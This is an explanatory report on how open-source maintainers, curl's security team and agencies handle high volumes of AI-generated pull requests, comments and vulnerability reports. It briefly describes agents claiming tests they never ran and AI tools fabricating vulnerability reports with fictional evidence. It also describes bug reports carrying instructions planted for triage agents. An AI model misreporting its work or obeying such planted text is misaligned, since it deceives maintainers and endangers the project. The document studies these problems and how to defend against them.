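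An earlier audit gave similar results for human text. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, found that only Pangram could limit wrongly flagged human text to one in 200 without losing accuracy. According to a summary by the business school Chicago Booth, all three commercial tools wrongly flagged less than 1% of human text. BFI's brief on the audit (2025) reports that free tools misclassified up to 78%.

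### Short, edited and second-language text

Many public comments are a sentence or two long, and detectors are much less reliable on short texts. An average over ten words varies more than an average over 200, so more human texts cross the threshold by accident. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, give a formula for detectors whose average score on human text doesn't change with length:

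false-flag rate = 1 − Φ(z × √(n/n₀))

Here n₀ is the text length used to set the threshold, n is the length of the new text, and Φ is the standard normal distribution. At length n₀, the threshold lies z standard deviations above the human average. For a 1% false-flag rate, z is 2.33. If n is a quarter of n₀, the square root is one half, so the threshold is only 1.16 standard deviations above the average at that length, and 12% of human texts exceed it.

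Janga and Zhan then set a threshold for Binoculars that was meant to flag 5% of human passages of 200 tokens (words or pieces of words). The same threshold flagged 17% of human passages at 50 tokens and 29% at ten. Two simpler detectors flagged very few short human texts but missed nearly all the short AI ones. Resetting the threshold for each length fixed the false flags, but Binoculars then caught only 11% of AI passages at ten tokens and 59% at 200. Janga and Zhan recommend that software return "not enough text" when it can't do better.

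Detection results for people writing in a second language depend heavily on the detector. Isley and colleagues ran two commercial detectors on applications submitted to a US master's program before ChatGPT's release. Each application included several essays of 250 to 500 words. GPTZero wrongly flagged at least one essay from 0.8% of applicants, and Pangram from 0.3%. The team found no higher rate among international applicants or those who had taken an English test. These rates include only firm "AI" verdicts, and errors were much more common when the team also counted "mixed" ones.

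In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) tested 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts by non-native speakers. On manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, the share wrongly flagged as AI-written ranged from 0% with Binoculars to 100% with a detector that ranks words by predictability. Editing by native speakers reduced one detector's false positive rate from 17% to 8% and raised another's from 20% to 27%. One of the researchers works for the company that supplied and edited the manuscripts.

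An agency that runs a free detector at its default setting could wrongly flag nearly every comment from some groups as AI-written. A good commercial detector makes far fewer of these mistakes on a full page of text, but it is less reliable on a short comment. The detector company Turnitin reported a significant gap in false flags between native and non-native writers only for texts below its 300-word minimum. The evidence that detectors mistake autistic people's writing for AI is still anecdotal.

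Partial AI use is harder to judge than either extreme. GPTZero's "AI written" category includes human text that an AI model has rewritten, so it may include text from a person who only asked a chatbot to fix their English. In *The Problem with AI Detector Companies*, Requarth quotes a journalist who ran three published articles through Pangram and got different verdicts from those in a research database that had used the same tool. One of the writers denied using AI, another said they had used it only to check grammar, and the third had sometimes pasted AI-edited sentences back into drafts. A single label can't distinguish these cases, and an institution may want to forbid only some of them.

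### How many flags are false

The chance that a flag is wrong depends on both the detector's error rates and the share of incoming text that AI wrote. Suppose an agency receives 10,000 comments, of which 5% are machine-written. A detector that catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will flag 475 machine-written comments and 95 human ones, so one in six of its flags is wrong.

The table varies those invented figures. The detector catches 95% of machine-written comments in every row.

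| Machine-written share | Human comments wrongly flagged | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 475 | 95 | 17% |
| 1% | 1% | 95 | 99 | 51% |
| 5% | 0.01% | 475 | 1 | 0.2% |

With the same detector, false flags outnumber correct ones when only 1% of comments are machine-written. The last row uses the false-flag rate that Pangram reports from its own audits, one in 10,000 (Jessica, 2026, *When is detecting AI-generated text worthwhile?*). If that rate held for public comments, false flags would almost disappear. But independent testers have confirmed very low rates on passages far longer than many comments.

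*Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (Ghaleb, 2026) reports a score of 97% for telling five known agents apart, on a measure that combines missed cases and false flags, but the candidates included no humans. AgenTag, which separates agents from people, scored 0.89 out of 1 on a sample split evenly between the two.

Horikawa and colleagues tested their detectors on commits in their natural proportions, with agents responsible for 5.9%. The best detector found half of the agents' commits, and only a third of its flags were correct. In every 10,000 commits, it would flag about 290 correctly and 590 incorrectly. Some of those 590 may actually have come from agents, because the team counted every commit without a recognized agent signature as human. Even so, a maintainer who rejected every flagged commit would turn away a lot of people's work.

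Correct flags also need careful handling, because many of the 475 in the invented docket may come from people who used a chatbot to express their own opinion. The detector can't distinguish these comments from ones that an agent filed on nobody's behalf.

A flag from an AI-text detector is safer as a reason to question the sender than as a reason to reject the submission. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, ran the detector Pangram on submissions to its 2026 track for position papers. It rejected 178 papers, or 18.4%, without review, and asked for evidence of substantial human engagement in another 123. The rejections made some sense because the conference's policy concerned how authors produced their text. A flag would be a much weaker reason to reject work at a software project that allows AI writing and requires human review.

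Detectors are also useful for estimating trends. In *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026) used Pangram's detector to track AI writing across more than 3,000 government documents. They advise emphasizing overall trends, with their uncertainty, over confident claims about any one document. Pangram, which partly funded the work, had an interest in a bolder conclusion. An agency could likewise estimate how much of a docket AI wrote without discounting any particular comment.

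### Judging the sender

Text is unreliable evidence of whether an agent wrote a submission, so projects have turned to the sender's record. Pipeline Mag's *Open Source Triages AI Slop by Sender, Not Code, and Newcomers Pay* (2026), an article labeled "AI-generated", says this disadvantages newcomers. Both of the transformers bot's published criteria describe the account rather than the code. A good patch from a month-old account could therefore be passed over unread, even though AI tools were supposed to help newcomers start contributing.

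Maintainers reply that they can't read everything. Pipeline Mag quotes Nicholas Tindle, who maintains the agent software AutoGPT, as saying that knowing a contributor hasn't just sent a batch of slop "makes it much easier to want to look". A contributor's record takes only seconds to check. A project that receives more submissions than its maintainers have time to review has to filter them somehow, and if it doesn't choose a filter, it will in effect favor whoever submits first or most often.

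Nobody knows how many human newcomers these filters turn away. Raskin and colleagues concede that the "slop" label may also catch poor work by inexperienced people. They are somewhat reassured that few authors protested, but a discouraged beginner may leave without protesting.

Pipeline Mag suggests relying on faults that a maintainer or bot can check in the submission itself, such as a failed build or a duplicate. Projects should run those checks first because they treat everyone alike, but they won't reduce the load enough. The four faults the article lists account for at most 200 of the 1,786 flagged requests, and many of the others required someone to judge whether the change made sense.

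The maintainers are right that they need to use the sender's record, but it is a better basis for deciding what to read first than for refusing submissions. GitHub moved in this direction in October 2026, when it let projects exempt established contributors from limits on open pull requests. New accounts can still submit, but they can have fewer requests open at once. Projects that close requests automatically can also invite people to resubmit if the closure was a mistake, as the bot at Electron, a toolkit for desktop apps, does.

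However, a newcomer at the back of a queue that never empties will never get a review. A project with ten hours a week for reviews could set aside one of them to read the work of two first-time contributors properly, at half an hour each, choosing them at random from those whose work passes the automatic checks. An agency has much less justification for judging commenters by their record, because someone commenting on a rule for the first time has the same right to consideration as a trade association that comments every month.

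## How open-source projects limit and sort submissions

A project can limit submissions without working out whether an agent sent them. Its maintainers can cap the number of open submissions per account, require evidence before they review, accept submissions only from people known to someone in the project, or stop taking outside code. All of these measures also affect people who write their own patches, and the stricter ones turn away more good work.

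### Apache DataFusion in autumn 2026

Apache DataFusion had about 300 open pull requests in summer 2026 and 500 by mid-October. The number of accounts opening their first pull request there each month more than tripled between June and October. One account opened 12 pull requests in under three hours, and several accounts sent work to more than 20 projects within 30 days. Lamb believes that most of the new pull requests came from short prompts to coding agents, with little human review. He infers this largely from the volume, so it is unclear how many agents were working unsupervised.

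The maintainers responded by limiting each outsider to three finished pull requests, banning fully autonomous agents, and closing neglected work sooner. They used a script to label the most prolific authors. They also moved contributors' tests to their own copies of the project, which cut the wait for a test job from more than seven hours on the worst days to minutes.

On December 1, Lamb wrote that the number of open pull requests was still climbing and that he didn't expect this to change. It might have risen further without the cap. Lamb also now sends more pull requests back for changes, which keeps them open longer.

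Lamb has also changed the order in which he reads submissions. He used to put newcomers first, because the project needed programmers and he saw teaching them as an investment. He now favors people who use the software, previous contributors, pull requests that other contributors have approved, and accounts more than a year old with a history elsewhere. He admits that newcomers will struggle to build a record if they need one to get reviewed, but is confident that motivated people will find a way. That seems right for an engineer whose company runs DataFusion, since he or she already counts as a user, but a student who wants to learn from the project may meet none of the four conditions.

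Approval by other contributors is also less reliable than it was. Lamb finds that maintainers increasingly approve pull requests based only on a coding agent's review, so he now rereads approved ones before anyone merges them.

### Caps on open pull requests

DataFusion's cap became a standard GitHub setting in June 2026, as GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* explains. Maintainers choose how many pull requests an account may have open at once if it lacks write access, the right to change the code directly. An account at its limit must close a pull request, or have one merged, before opening another. Pull requests that an agent opens for a user count toward that user's limit.

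Draft pull requests don't count toward the limit, so contributors can still show unfinished work. Maintainers can also exempt trusted outsiders, without giving them write access, by adding them to a bypass list that holds up to 100 people, according to GitHub. An organization can set one limit for all its projects, as GitHub's *Set pull request limits at the organization level* describes.

A cap is a small burden on careful contributors. If the limit is three, someone with four finished fixes has to hold one back, and the maintainers learn which three that person considers most important. Mike McQuaid of Homebrew, a tool for installing software, told GitHub that enthusiastic users had long sent many pull requests needing nearly the same review, and that AI had increased the number. The cap lets Homebrew keep accepting outside work at a rate its maintainers can handle.

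However, a cap limits the pull requests from each account, not the total. A project with a cap of three could still receive 60 finished pull requests from 20 accounts.

| Who sends the 60 (invented figures) | How many can be open at once |
|---|---|
| 1 account | 3 |
| 10 accounts, 6 each | 30 |
| 20 accounts, 3 each | 60 |
| 60 accounts, 1 each | 60 |

The pull requests that maintainers flag as slop come mostly from many accounts that each send only a few, as in the last row. In the sample that Raskin and colleagues collected, the median account had one flagged request, and at least three quarters had no more than two. A lifetime limit of one flagged request per account across all projects would be far stricter than any real cap, but it would have removed only 40% of the flagged requests, leaving 1,074 of 1,786.

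The effect would have been smaller still at individual projects. A limit of one request per account would have stopped 35 of the 291 flagged requests at click (12%) and 156 of the 454 at transformers (34%). These figures may understate a cap's effect, because an account with one flagged request could have sent others that maintainers closed without a label.

A cap also limits only how many requests an account has open at once. If a project closed each request after six hours, about the median for rejected requests in that sample, an account with a cap of three could send it 12 requests a day. Because faster closure lets an account send more, a project that closes requests quickly should also block accounts that keep sending poor work.

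If all 500 of DataFusion's open pull requests had been finished work from outsiders, 167 accounts could have supplied them without exceeding a limit of three each. The account that sent 12 would have had to hold back nine, so the limit works well against bursts from a single account.

The cap applies within a single project, so it doesn't stop an account from sending one pull request to each of hundreds of projects. GitHub acknowledges this and says it is exploring controls that work across projects. A cap also doesn't keep agents out. In July, Rouault (2026) announced a cap of three for the mapping software MapServer in *Limit open pull requests from users without write access*, because the project was receiving pull requests from agents that he was "personally unwilling to review". Each of those agents' accounts may still have three open, so a maintainer who wants no pull requests from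 agents also needs a rule against them.

GitHub has published testimonials for the cap but no measurements of its effect. The cap has little downside, so a project with a few very active senders has good reason to try it anyway.

### Evidence, testing and quick closure

Some projects require proof of testing before reviewing a change. Maintainers can use GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service, to close pull requests whose descriptions include none. In the sample Raskin and colleagues studied, bots cited missing verification in ten cases. The requirement screens out senders who never read the instructions, and it also applies to a single submission from a new account.

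An agent can write a convincing account of tests it never ran, so a project gets better evidence by asking for a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new code. The project's own software can confirm both results before a maintainer looks at the submission. This works well for bug fixes but is less useful for new features, where the main question is often whether the project wants them.

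Running tests on the contributor's computing allowance, as DataFusion does, reduces the load on the project's computers but not the time maintainers spend reading submissions. It suits projects with slow tests and many outside contributors, though contributors with small allowances may now be the ones who wait.

Closing submissions quickly saves maintainers reading time, but they will sometimes reject good work. Lamb had always been reluctant to close pull requests, but he changed his mind after deciding that people who ignored review comments, or had an agent answer them, were in effect stealing his attention. His rule at least gives senders a chance to answer a question before their pull request is closed.

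The maintainers of Joplin, a note-taking app, went further and closed newcomers' pull requests without review. Joplin's *Pull requests from new contributors are temporarily paused* gives limited capacity as the reason and does not mention AI. One person who had contributed for a year asked whether they could continue. Another pointed out that unfinished pull requests can be useful even if nobody merges them, because other users copy the changes into their own versions. A project that closes pull requests from a group of contributors should therefore say exactly who is in the group and leave the closed code where people can find it.

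Maintainers may prefer to hide spam and abusive submissions altogether, and since July 2026 they have been able to archive pull requests, singly or in bulk. According to GitHub's *Repository admins can archive pull requests* (2026), archiving closes and locks a request and leaves it visible only to the project's administrators. Everyone else gets a "not found" page. This keeps the record for legal purposes, but outsiders can no longer count what a project rejected.

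### Vouching

Vouching requires every newcomer to get approval before sending code. This can reduce submissions from large numbers of contributors who each send only one, which a cap per contributor doesn't stop. Mitchell Hashimoto, who created the terminal program Ghostty, released software for this called Vouch (Willison, *Vouch*, early February 2026).

Ghostty's contribution guide sets out the process:

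1. A newcomer opens a discussion and briefly describes the change they want to make and why.
2. They write the request themselves, without AI.
3. A maintainer who approves replies with a one-word command, and the software adds the newcomer to a list.
4. The newcomer can then send pull requests without asking again.

Vouch automatically closes pull requests from people who are not on a project's list of trusted contributors. Maintainers can also "denounce" someone, which blocks them. Vouch can read other projects' lists, so a person trusted by one project can start work at another straight away.

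Maintainers still have to read each request, but a short request takes less time to read than a patch. They can also say no before anyone spends time on the code. The main weakness is that an agent can write the request, and maintainers have no reliable way to enforce the rule against AI writing. A person can also earn approval honestly and then hand the account to an agent. Vouch automatically admits accounts marked as bots, which is convenient for a project's own tools, but maintainers who want to keep outside agents away may want to check that exemption.

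When projects share their lists of approved and denounced contributors, trusted contributors don't have to apply to each project, but mistakes also spread. Someone a maintainer denounces after a quarrel could lose access to other projects where nobody knows what happened. It would be safer for projects to import each other's approvals automatically but treat denunciations as a reason to look more closely.

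Vouching may also narrow the range of people who get in. *Open Source Stewardship Communities* warns that people tend to form ties with others like themselves, so a system that relies on insiders' approval can keep admitting people like them. Ghostty reduces this risk by letting strangers apply with a description of the work instead of a personal connection. The system suits projects whose maintainers already talk to users in discussions or chat. Vouch's documentation still describes it as experimental and gives no figures on how many people apply or how many good contributors give up.

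### Closing a project to outside code

In February 2026 GitHub gave projects two stronger settings, described in *New repository settings for configuring pull request access* (2026). One turns pull requests off and hides the existing ones from everybody. GitHub recommends it for read-only copies of a project and for published code whose owners don't want contributions. The other lets only collaborators open pull requests, while everyone can still read and comment on them. Collaborators have write access, so a project that uses this setting must let outsiders change its code before they can open a pull request, which is a lot of trust to give someone for a first patch. A cap with a bypass list avoids this problem.

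Several active projects have stopped accepting or restricted outside code while still asking for other kinds of help. *PRs NOT Welcome* (MacManus, 2026) describes the policy of Flue, a framework for building agents, and *Open Source Stewardship Communities* covers Ladybird, Codex and Symfony Language Tools.

| Project | Outside code | What outsiders can still offer |
|---|---|---|
| tldraw, a drawing toolkit | Software closes it automatically | Bug reports and discussion |
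| Flue | Software closes it and turns it into a bug report or discussion | Bug reports, proposed fixes and feature requests |
| Ladybird, a web browser | Maintainers don't accept it | Bug reports, testing and technical discussion |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | By invitation only | Bug reports, analysis and context |
| Symfony Language Tools, for a web framework | Pull requests are off | Bug reports and context |

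Projects may also limit submissions for reasons other than AI. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) cautions that Ladybird's policy doesn't show that AI was the only cause.

Ruiz (2026), in *Stay away from my trash!*, says tldraw was receiving pull requests from people who had apparently told an AI tool to fix a reported issue and submitted whatever it produced. The code looked good and passed the tests, and the team merged some of it. Then Ruiz noticed that these contributors almost always ignored the project's template, and that many abandoned large changes because they had not signed the required legal agreement. When he tried to repair some of these changes with his own AI tool, he kept thinking it would have been easier to start from scratch.

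Ruiz doesn't object to AI-written code and expects his own team to use AI. He argues that outsiders saved maintainers work by supplying code when it was hard to write, but that the hard part now is knowing what to build, which outsiders seldom know. He recalls adding new arrowheads to another drawing program years ago. The useful part was working out with the maintainers how users would choose an arrowhead, and he thinks writing the final code today would be "almost ceremonial". He concludes that outside code is probably worth "less than zero" if maintainers can't easily tell good patches from bad.

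An invented example shows when he would be right. Suppose a maintainer takes half an hour to review an outside patch and accepts one in five. Each accepted patch takes two and a half hours of review. If the maintainer could direct an agent to make the same change and check the result in 40 minutes, using the outside patch wastes nearly two hours. If the maintainer could accept four patches in five, each accepted patch would take under 38 minutes, and using outside code would be slightly faster. The argument for closing projects to outside code therefore depends on the proportion of good patches as well as on how easy code has become to produce, and screening out bad patches early weakens it.

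The calculation also leaves out the effects on people. Contributors learn how a project works by sending patches and getting reviews, and maintainers learn whom they can trust with more responsibility. *Open Source Stewardship Communities* argues that a few maintainers with capable agents can keep a project busy for years while nobody is preparing to replace them. Users with unusual needs can still ask for a feature, but they can no longer improve its chances by building it.

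Newcomers may have been losing this training anyway. In *Contributing to open-source software in 2026*, Aman describes learning the code of llama.cpp by writing, checking and testing changes by hand when agents were weaker, and thinks the window for learning that way "has mostly closed". Lamb believes that AI tools now teach programming better than overworked maintainers do. Newcomers can also miss out on mentoring at an open project. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) reports that organizers of a quantum-computing hackathon saw maintainers spend time reviewing unverified AI contributions instead of mentoring.

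But an AI tutor can't show the maintainers that its student is careful, patient and likely to stay. A closed project needs another way to find that out. Its maintainers could invite people who write excellent bug reports to try a small fix, or reserve some time for mentored work, as *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* recommends.

Closing a project to outside submissions is therefore easier to defend for a company than for volunteers, because a company can hire its next maintainer and volunteers usually have to recruit from among their contributors. The closures are too recent to show whether these projects will run short of maintainers, so the size of the loss is not yet known.

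### Triage by the project's own agents

Some projects use agents to sort what outsiders send. The best-documented case is the AI SDK, Vercel's toolkit for building AI applications. By late June 2026 it had more than 1,000 open issues, which include bug reports and feature requests, and almost 800 open pull requests. *Building a software factory for AI SDK* (Grammel and Dodds, 2026) describes a set of agents that each have one task: classifying submissions, reproducing bugs, analyzing feature requests, writing changes or reviewing them. A person decides on every merge and reviews risky changes, such as new public features, much more closely than documentation corrections.

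For example, a user asked in July for a way to exclude certain websites from an AI model's searches. One of Vercel's agents labeled this a feature request. Another wrote a short program to confirm that the option didn't exist, then drafted a specification. A third built the feature and tested it by blocking Wikipedia, and a fourth reviewed the change. Grammel read the evidence and the code before merging the change.

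Open issues fell 17%, from 1,022 in late June to 844 by early August. The agents also wrote 25–35% of the pull requests the team merged each week. Grammel and Dodds don't say what happened to the backlog of almost 800 pull requests, so it's unclear from their results whether the system helps with submissions from outside agents. They also give no error rate for the issues that agents closed. Vercel sells the services the system runs on.

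The Astro web framework project reports a larger improvement, from over 200 open issues to about 30 in several months. In *How we built a software factory*, Phillips describes separate agents that reproduce a bug, find its cause, check that it really is a bug, and fix it. Separating these steps helps because a single agent tends to produce a fix even when nothing is wrong. The person who reported the bug then tries the fix, and the system opens a pull request only if it works. Some of the checking is therefore done by someone who has a reason to do it and the right setup. Phillips's account is partly promotional, since it recommends the framework that grew out of this work.

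These agents need supervision too. Astro's agent kept changing one condition in the code to fix related bugs, and each change broke something else. The agent stopped doing this after the maintainers added a comment explaining what the condition was for. At tldraw, Ruiz had an AI tool that turned his hasty notes into polished bug reports, some of which described problems that didn't exist. Outsiders' AI tools then wrote fixes for those problems. His rough notes had never caused this trouble, because nobody would have worked on such unpromising reports.

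Triage agents also create a security risk, because anybody can write a bug report containing instructions meant for the agent that reads it. Vercel runs each agent in an isolated environment that holds only the passwords and keys its task requires, and restricts its network access. For a small volunteer project, building and maintaining all this may take more time than it saves. Triage agents suit projects with paid staff, good tests and a large backlog of bug reports.

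### Choosing a control

Afroz and colleagues asked 229 open-source practitioners how likely they were to adopt various remedies.

| Remedy | Likely or very likely to adopt |
|---|---|
| Stricter automated tests | 73% |
| Closing submissions with obvious warning signs, without review | 71% |
| Making contributors show that they understand their work | 67% |
| Using AI reviewers as a first filter | 48% |
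| Requiring verified identity or a trusted member's endorsement | 39% |
| Sharing triage among more people | 34% |

The survey answers show what people are willing to do, not necessarily what works. The two most popular remedies need little new effort. Afroz and colleagues warn of a "rigidity trap", in which projects keep choosing low-effort defenses that protect reviewers now but shut out contributors the projects will need later. This is plausible, but the survey can't test it.

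There seems to be no controlled before-and-after study of any of these measures. The figures from DataFusion, Vercel and Astro come from the people who made the changes, and none has a comparison group. Because projects adopted GitHub's cap at different times, researchers could use public data to compare how long contributors waited for a review, and how many newcomers had work merged, before and after each project's change. They would need to start soon, since archived pull requests disappear from public view.

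Until then, a small volunteer project should start with the controls that are easiest to reverse. It could cap submissions at two or three per contributor and have software check that each bug fix comes with a working test. If the tests cause delays, contributors can run them in their own copies of the project. If single submissions from strangers still take up most of the reviewers' time, vouching is the natural next step. A project that still ends up closing to outside code should publish a date for reconsidering the decision and tell people how to earn an invitation.

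## Handling vulnerability reports found by AI

Turning away vulnerability reports is riskier than turning away outside patches, where maintainers lose only the good work they reject. If they reject a report of a real flaw, the flaw stays in the software, and an attacker with similar AI tools can find it too. The best-documented example of a project handling AI-found reports is curl, a program and library for transferring data over the internet. Its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, estimates that it has about thirty billion installations, in everything from phones to cars.

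Almost all of curl's experience is with people who used AI to find or describe a flaw. Stenberg (2026) writes in *ignore the slop* that, by October 2026, all of the hundreds of reports from the previous few months had involved AI to some extent. He judges this largely by the reports' language, length and detail, so his assessment doesn't show how many came from agents working alone.

### Why reports are harder to turn away than patches

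Some opponents of AI have urged Stenberg to ignore these reports. He answers that most are accurate, and that ignoring a proven flaw because an AI model found it would betray curl's users. No law requires the maintainers to fix anything, but some of them sell support for curl under contracts that require them to deliver secure releases.

Patches are also easier to filter than vulnerability reports. curl's maintainers run about 200 automated jobs on each pull request and don't need to look at it until it passes, as Stenberg explains in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*. Automated jobs can't determine whether odd behavior in the software endangers anyone, so the security team has to verify each report and judge how serious it is. If the flaw is real, the team also writes a patch, works out which version introduced the flaw, and publishes an advisory, as Stenberg (2026) describes in *The pressure*.

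In July 2025 Stenberg estimated that a report took three or four people half an hour to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours in total. By October 2026 he estimated "hours to days per issue" in the slides for a talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*. Good reports take longer than bad ones because the team can dismiss obvious nonsense in minutes. The slides also include an example from Contrast Security in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, reviewing them would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan.

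Even refusing a report can take months. Security teams track vulnerabilities by CVE number, a public identifier, and curl's maintainers assign these numbers for their own software. A reporter who disagrees with their decision can appeal to MITRE, which oversees the system. In one case, exploiting the flaw required a web address with an illegal leading dot and, in practice, an attacker who already had local access. The maintainers fixed the bug in December 2025 but thought an attack too unlikely to warrant a CVE number. The reporter appealed, and MITRE contacted the maintainers three times between February and June before agreeing with them.

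### From invented reports to accurate ones

In April 2019 curl began a bug bounty through the reporting platform HackerOne, paying people for confirmed vulnerabilities. Over the next five and a half years the maintainers received 477 reports. About 15% described real vulnerabilities, 19% ordinary bugs, and 65% neither.

Vulnerability reports fabricated by AI became a serious problem in 2025. In one example from Stenberg's slides, the function said to be at fault didn't exist, the crash didn't happen, and the debugging session offered as proof was fictional. By July he considered about a fifth of that year's submissions AI slop, and only about 5% of all submissions had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities.

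Some people suggested charging reporters a fee and refunding it for proper reports. Stenberg decided against it because international payments and refunds would create more work and a fee would keep out some people with real findings. The project instead ended the bounty on January 31, 2026, after 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and more than $100,000 in rewards.

Reports did fall at first, although some slop still arrived, as Stenberg wrote in his weekly report of February 12. But the project had also moved from HackerOne to GitHub's private reporting form, which may have put some people off. It returned to HackerOne in March, still without a bounty, and reports soon arrived faster than ever. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that most of these were accurate.

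| Period | Reports to curl | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to late 2024 | About 6 a month | 15% |
| First half of 2025 | About 2 a week | About 5% |
| March and April 2026 | About double the 2025 rate | 15–16% |
| May 2026 | More than 1 a day | – |
| Several days in October 2026 | About 10 a day | – |

When someone asked what curl had done to improve the reports, Stenberg, who posts as bagder, replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". His answer leaves out the end of curl's bounty, which may have discouraged people who were guessing. But better tools are the more plausible explanation, because people from 27 other projects told him they had seen the same trend, and it is unlikely that they had all just dropped a bounty.

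Accurate reports have been harder on curl's maintainers than invented ones. By mid-November 2026, they had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, according to Stenberg, compared with 73 from bounty reports in the five and a half years to late 2024. On one Thursday in May they received 18 reports within 24 hours, he wrote in his weekly report of May 18. He was already working at least 50 hours a week on curl, and that month he wrote that his wife had for the first time raised concerns about his hours.

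### A month without reports

The curl maintainers stopped accepting vulnerability reports throughout July 2026. Stenberg (2026) announced in *curl summer of bliss* that the HackerOne form would close on July 1 and reopen on August 3, and that the team would ignore emailed reports. Customers with paid support contracts kept their normal service. The maintainers also delayed the next release by two weeks to leave time for any backlog.

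Stenberg conceded that attackers probably wouldn't rest during July. The pause gave the team a break but doesn't seem to have reduced the number of reports for long. Stenberg (2026) wrote in August that the first report came within 30 minutes of the form reopening. By early September the team again had a long queue of reports, mostly from the security company Aisle, according to his weekly report of September 5.

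Pausing vulnerability reports for a month is reasonable for minor flaws, which can usually wait. A project that does this should still provide a way to report flaws that attackers are already using. During its pause, curl offered this only to paying customers, so anyone else with an urgent report had to wait until August.

### Moving minor reports into public view

In October curl received about ten new reports a day for several days. Even by the low end of Stenberg's 2025 estimate, handling them would take 15 hours of work a day, far more than a small and largely part-time team could give. In response, the maintainers have asked people since October 26 to report flaws of LOW or MEDIUM severity as public GitHub issues, and only HIGH or CRITICAL ones in private (Stenberg, 2026, *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*). More than 90% of submissions in recent years were below HIGH.

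The curl team considered dismissing all LOW reports but decided it couldn't, because someone else in the CVE system would assign CVE numbers to the real ones. Handling them in public lets more people help, though each report still takes the same amount of work. Researchers already use AI tools to search curl's security fixes for related mistakes as soon as a release comes out, and they can now do this before the release. Public reports should also reduce duplicates, because people can check whether a problem has already been reported.

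Stenberg's *Scrutinize our assessments* describes a process in which a maintainer labels a possible vulnerability "ASSESS" and anyone may comment on it. The maintainers then change the label to LOW, MEDIUM or NONE, and they will reconsider if someone offers a convincing objection.

Publishing a flaw lets attackers read about it before users have the fix. Stenberg accepts this risk for minor flaws and isn't very worried that somebody will publish a serious one by mistake, because reporters almost never understate what they have found. That seems reasonable for a team this overloaded, though attackers can sometimes combine several minor flaws into a serious attack. It is too early to tell whether outsiders will do enough of the work to justify the risk.

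The maintainers also lowered the limit on open pull requests to two per contributor, whether or not the contributor uses AI. In his weekly report of October 24, Stenberg attributes the lower limit to a steep rise in AI-aided changes, often with long generated explanations that some contributors probably didn't understand. The limit doesn't apply to vulnerability reports, but curl's disclosure policy encourages people to report minor flaws by pull request, so someone with twenty minor flaws to report could presumably have only two of those pull requests open at a time.

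### An invited channel

In October 2026, Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, which searches open-source projects for vulnerabilities if their maintainers sign up. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models had found over 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities in six months, but people had been able to review only about 6,000. Enrolled projects receive findings without waiting for human review. According to Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* page, the service is for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

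curl enrolled at the end of October. On November 5 its maintainers received an automated email with 45 claimed vulnerabilities, one rated MEDIUM and 44 rated LOW, along with 23 ordinary bugs. This was an autonomous submission with both a mandate from its operator and admission from the project. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's verdicts on the 45, which the table compares with the reports from the bounty's early years.

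| Maintainers' verdict | Reports, 2019–2024 | OSS Scanner, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 15% | 5 (11%) |
| Ordinary bug | 19% | 36 (80%) |
| Not a bug | 65% | 3 (7%) |
| Completely wrong | – | 1 (2%) |

The scanner was good at finding faults but poor at judging their importance. It identified real problems in 41 of 45 cases, but the maintainers accepted only five as vulnerabilities, all of them LOW. This was partly because they had recently raised their standard for LOW. One report was completely wrong, and its suggested change would have introduced the vulnerability it described.

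Other AI-assisted searches of curl also produced few confirmed vulnerabilities. In May, a scan with Anthropic's Mythos model listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, and the maintainers accepted one. In June, an engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits, presumably using OpenAI's models, spent a week on curl and reported 22 issues of varying severity. As of Stenberg's June 12 weekly report, the maintainers were treating one of them as a confirmed vulnerability.

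By enrolling, the maintainers got a known sender and a write-up for each finding, with a reproducer and often a suggested patch. They can also leave, and Stenberg thinks it would be reasonable to reconsider taking part if the findings stay this trivial. He believes other people with AI tools would probably have found the same flaws and reported them separately, so the batch may have saved curl some duplicate reports.

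But enrolling didn't make the findings quicker to assess. The reports were too long, most of the fixes still took human effort, and eleven of the bugs remained open on November 18. All 45 findings came in one email, so Stenberg had to file them as separate issues, which he did over several days to ease the load on the team. The maintainers had also agreed to receive findings that nobody had checked, so the work of sorting them moved from Anthropic to curl.

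The year's most alarming report came before curl enrolled. On September 15, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported a flaw found with OSS Scanner, which had not yet launched publicly. Under rare conditions, a malicious server could run its own code on the computer of someone uploading a file to it. The maintainers confirmed the flaw within hours, rated it HIGH, and shortened the release cycle by two weeks to release the fix sooner. Tong had used AI but reported the flaw as a named person and included a reproducer that Stenberg called "awesome". A rule that accepted AI findings only through services curl had joined would have excluded this report.

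### Whether curl is typical

According to HackerOne's figures, reports to curl rose sharply in 2025, while reports to other open-source projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby, Node and Rails, changed little or fell slightly. HackerOne lowers a reporter's reputation when a project rejects a report as invalid, but Stenberg found that this hardly deterred new users, who could open another account.

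By spring 2026 many other projects were in a similar position. When Stenberg asked informally on social media, members of projects including the Linux kernel, Firefox and Python reported the same trend. People with the problem had more reason to answer. Their replies suggest that the flood is widespread, but they don't show how severe it is at each project.

Anthropic publishes figures on the findings it has reported to open-source projects. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes the totals for May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November.

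| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Findings reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received them | 281 | 680 |
| Findings with a known patch | 97 | 629 |
| Findings without a known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

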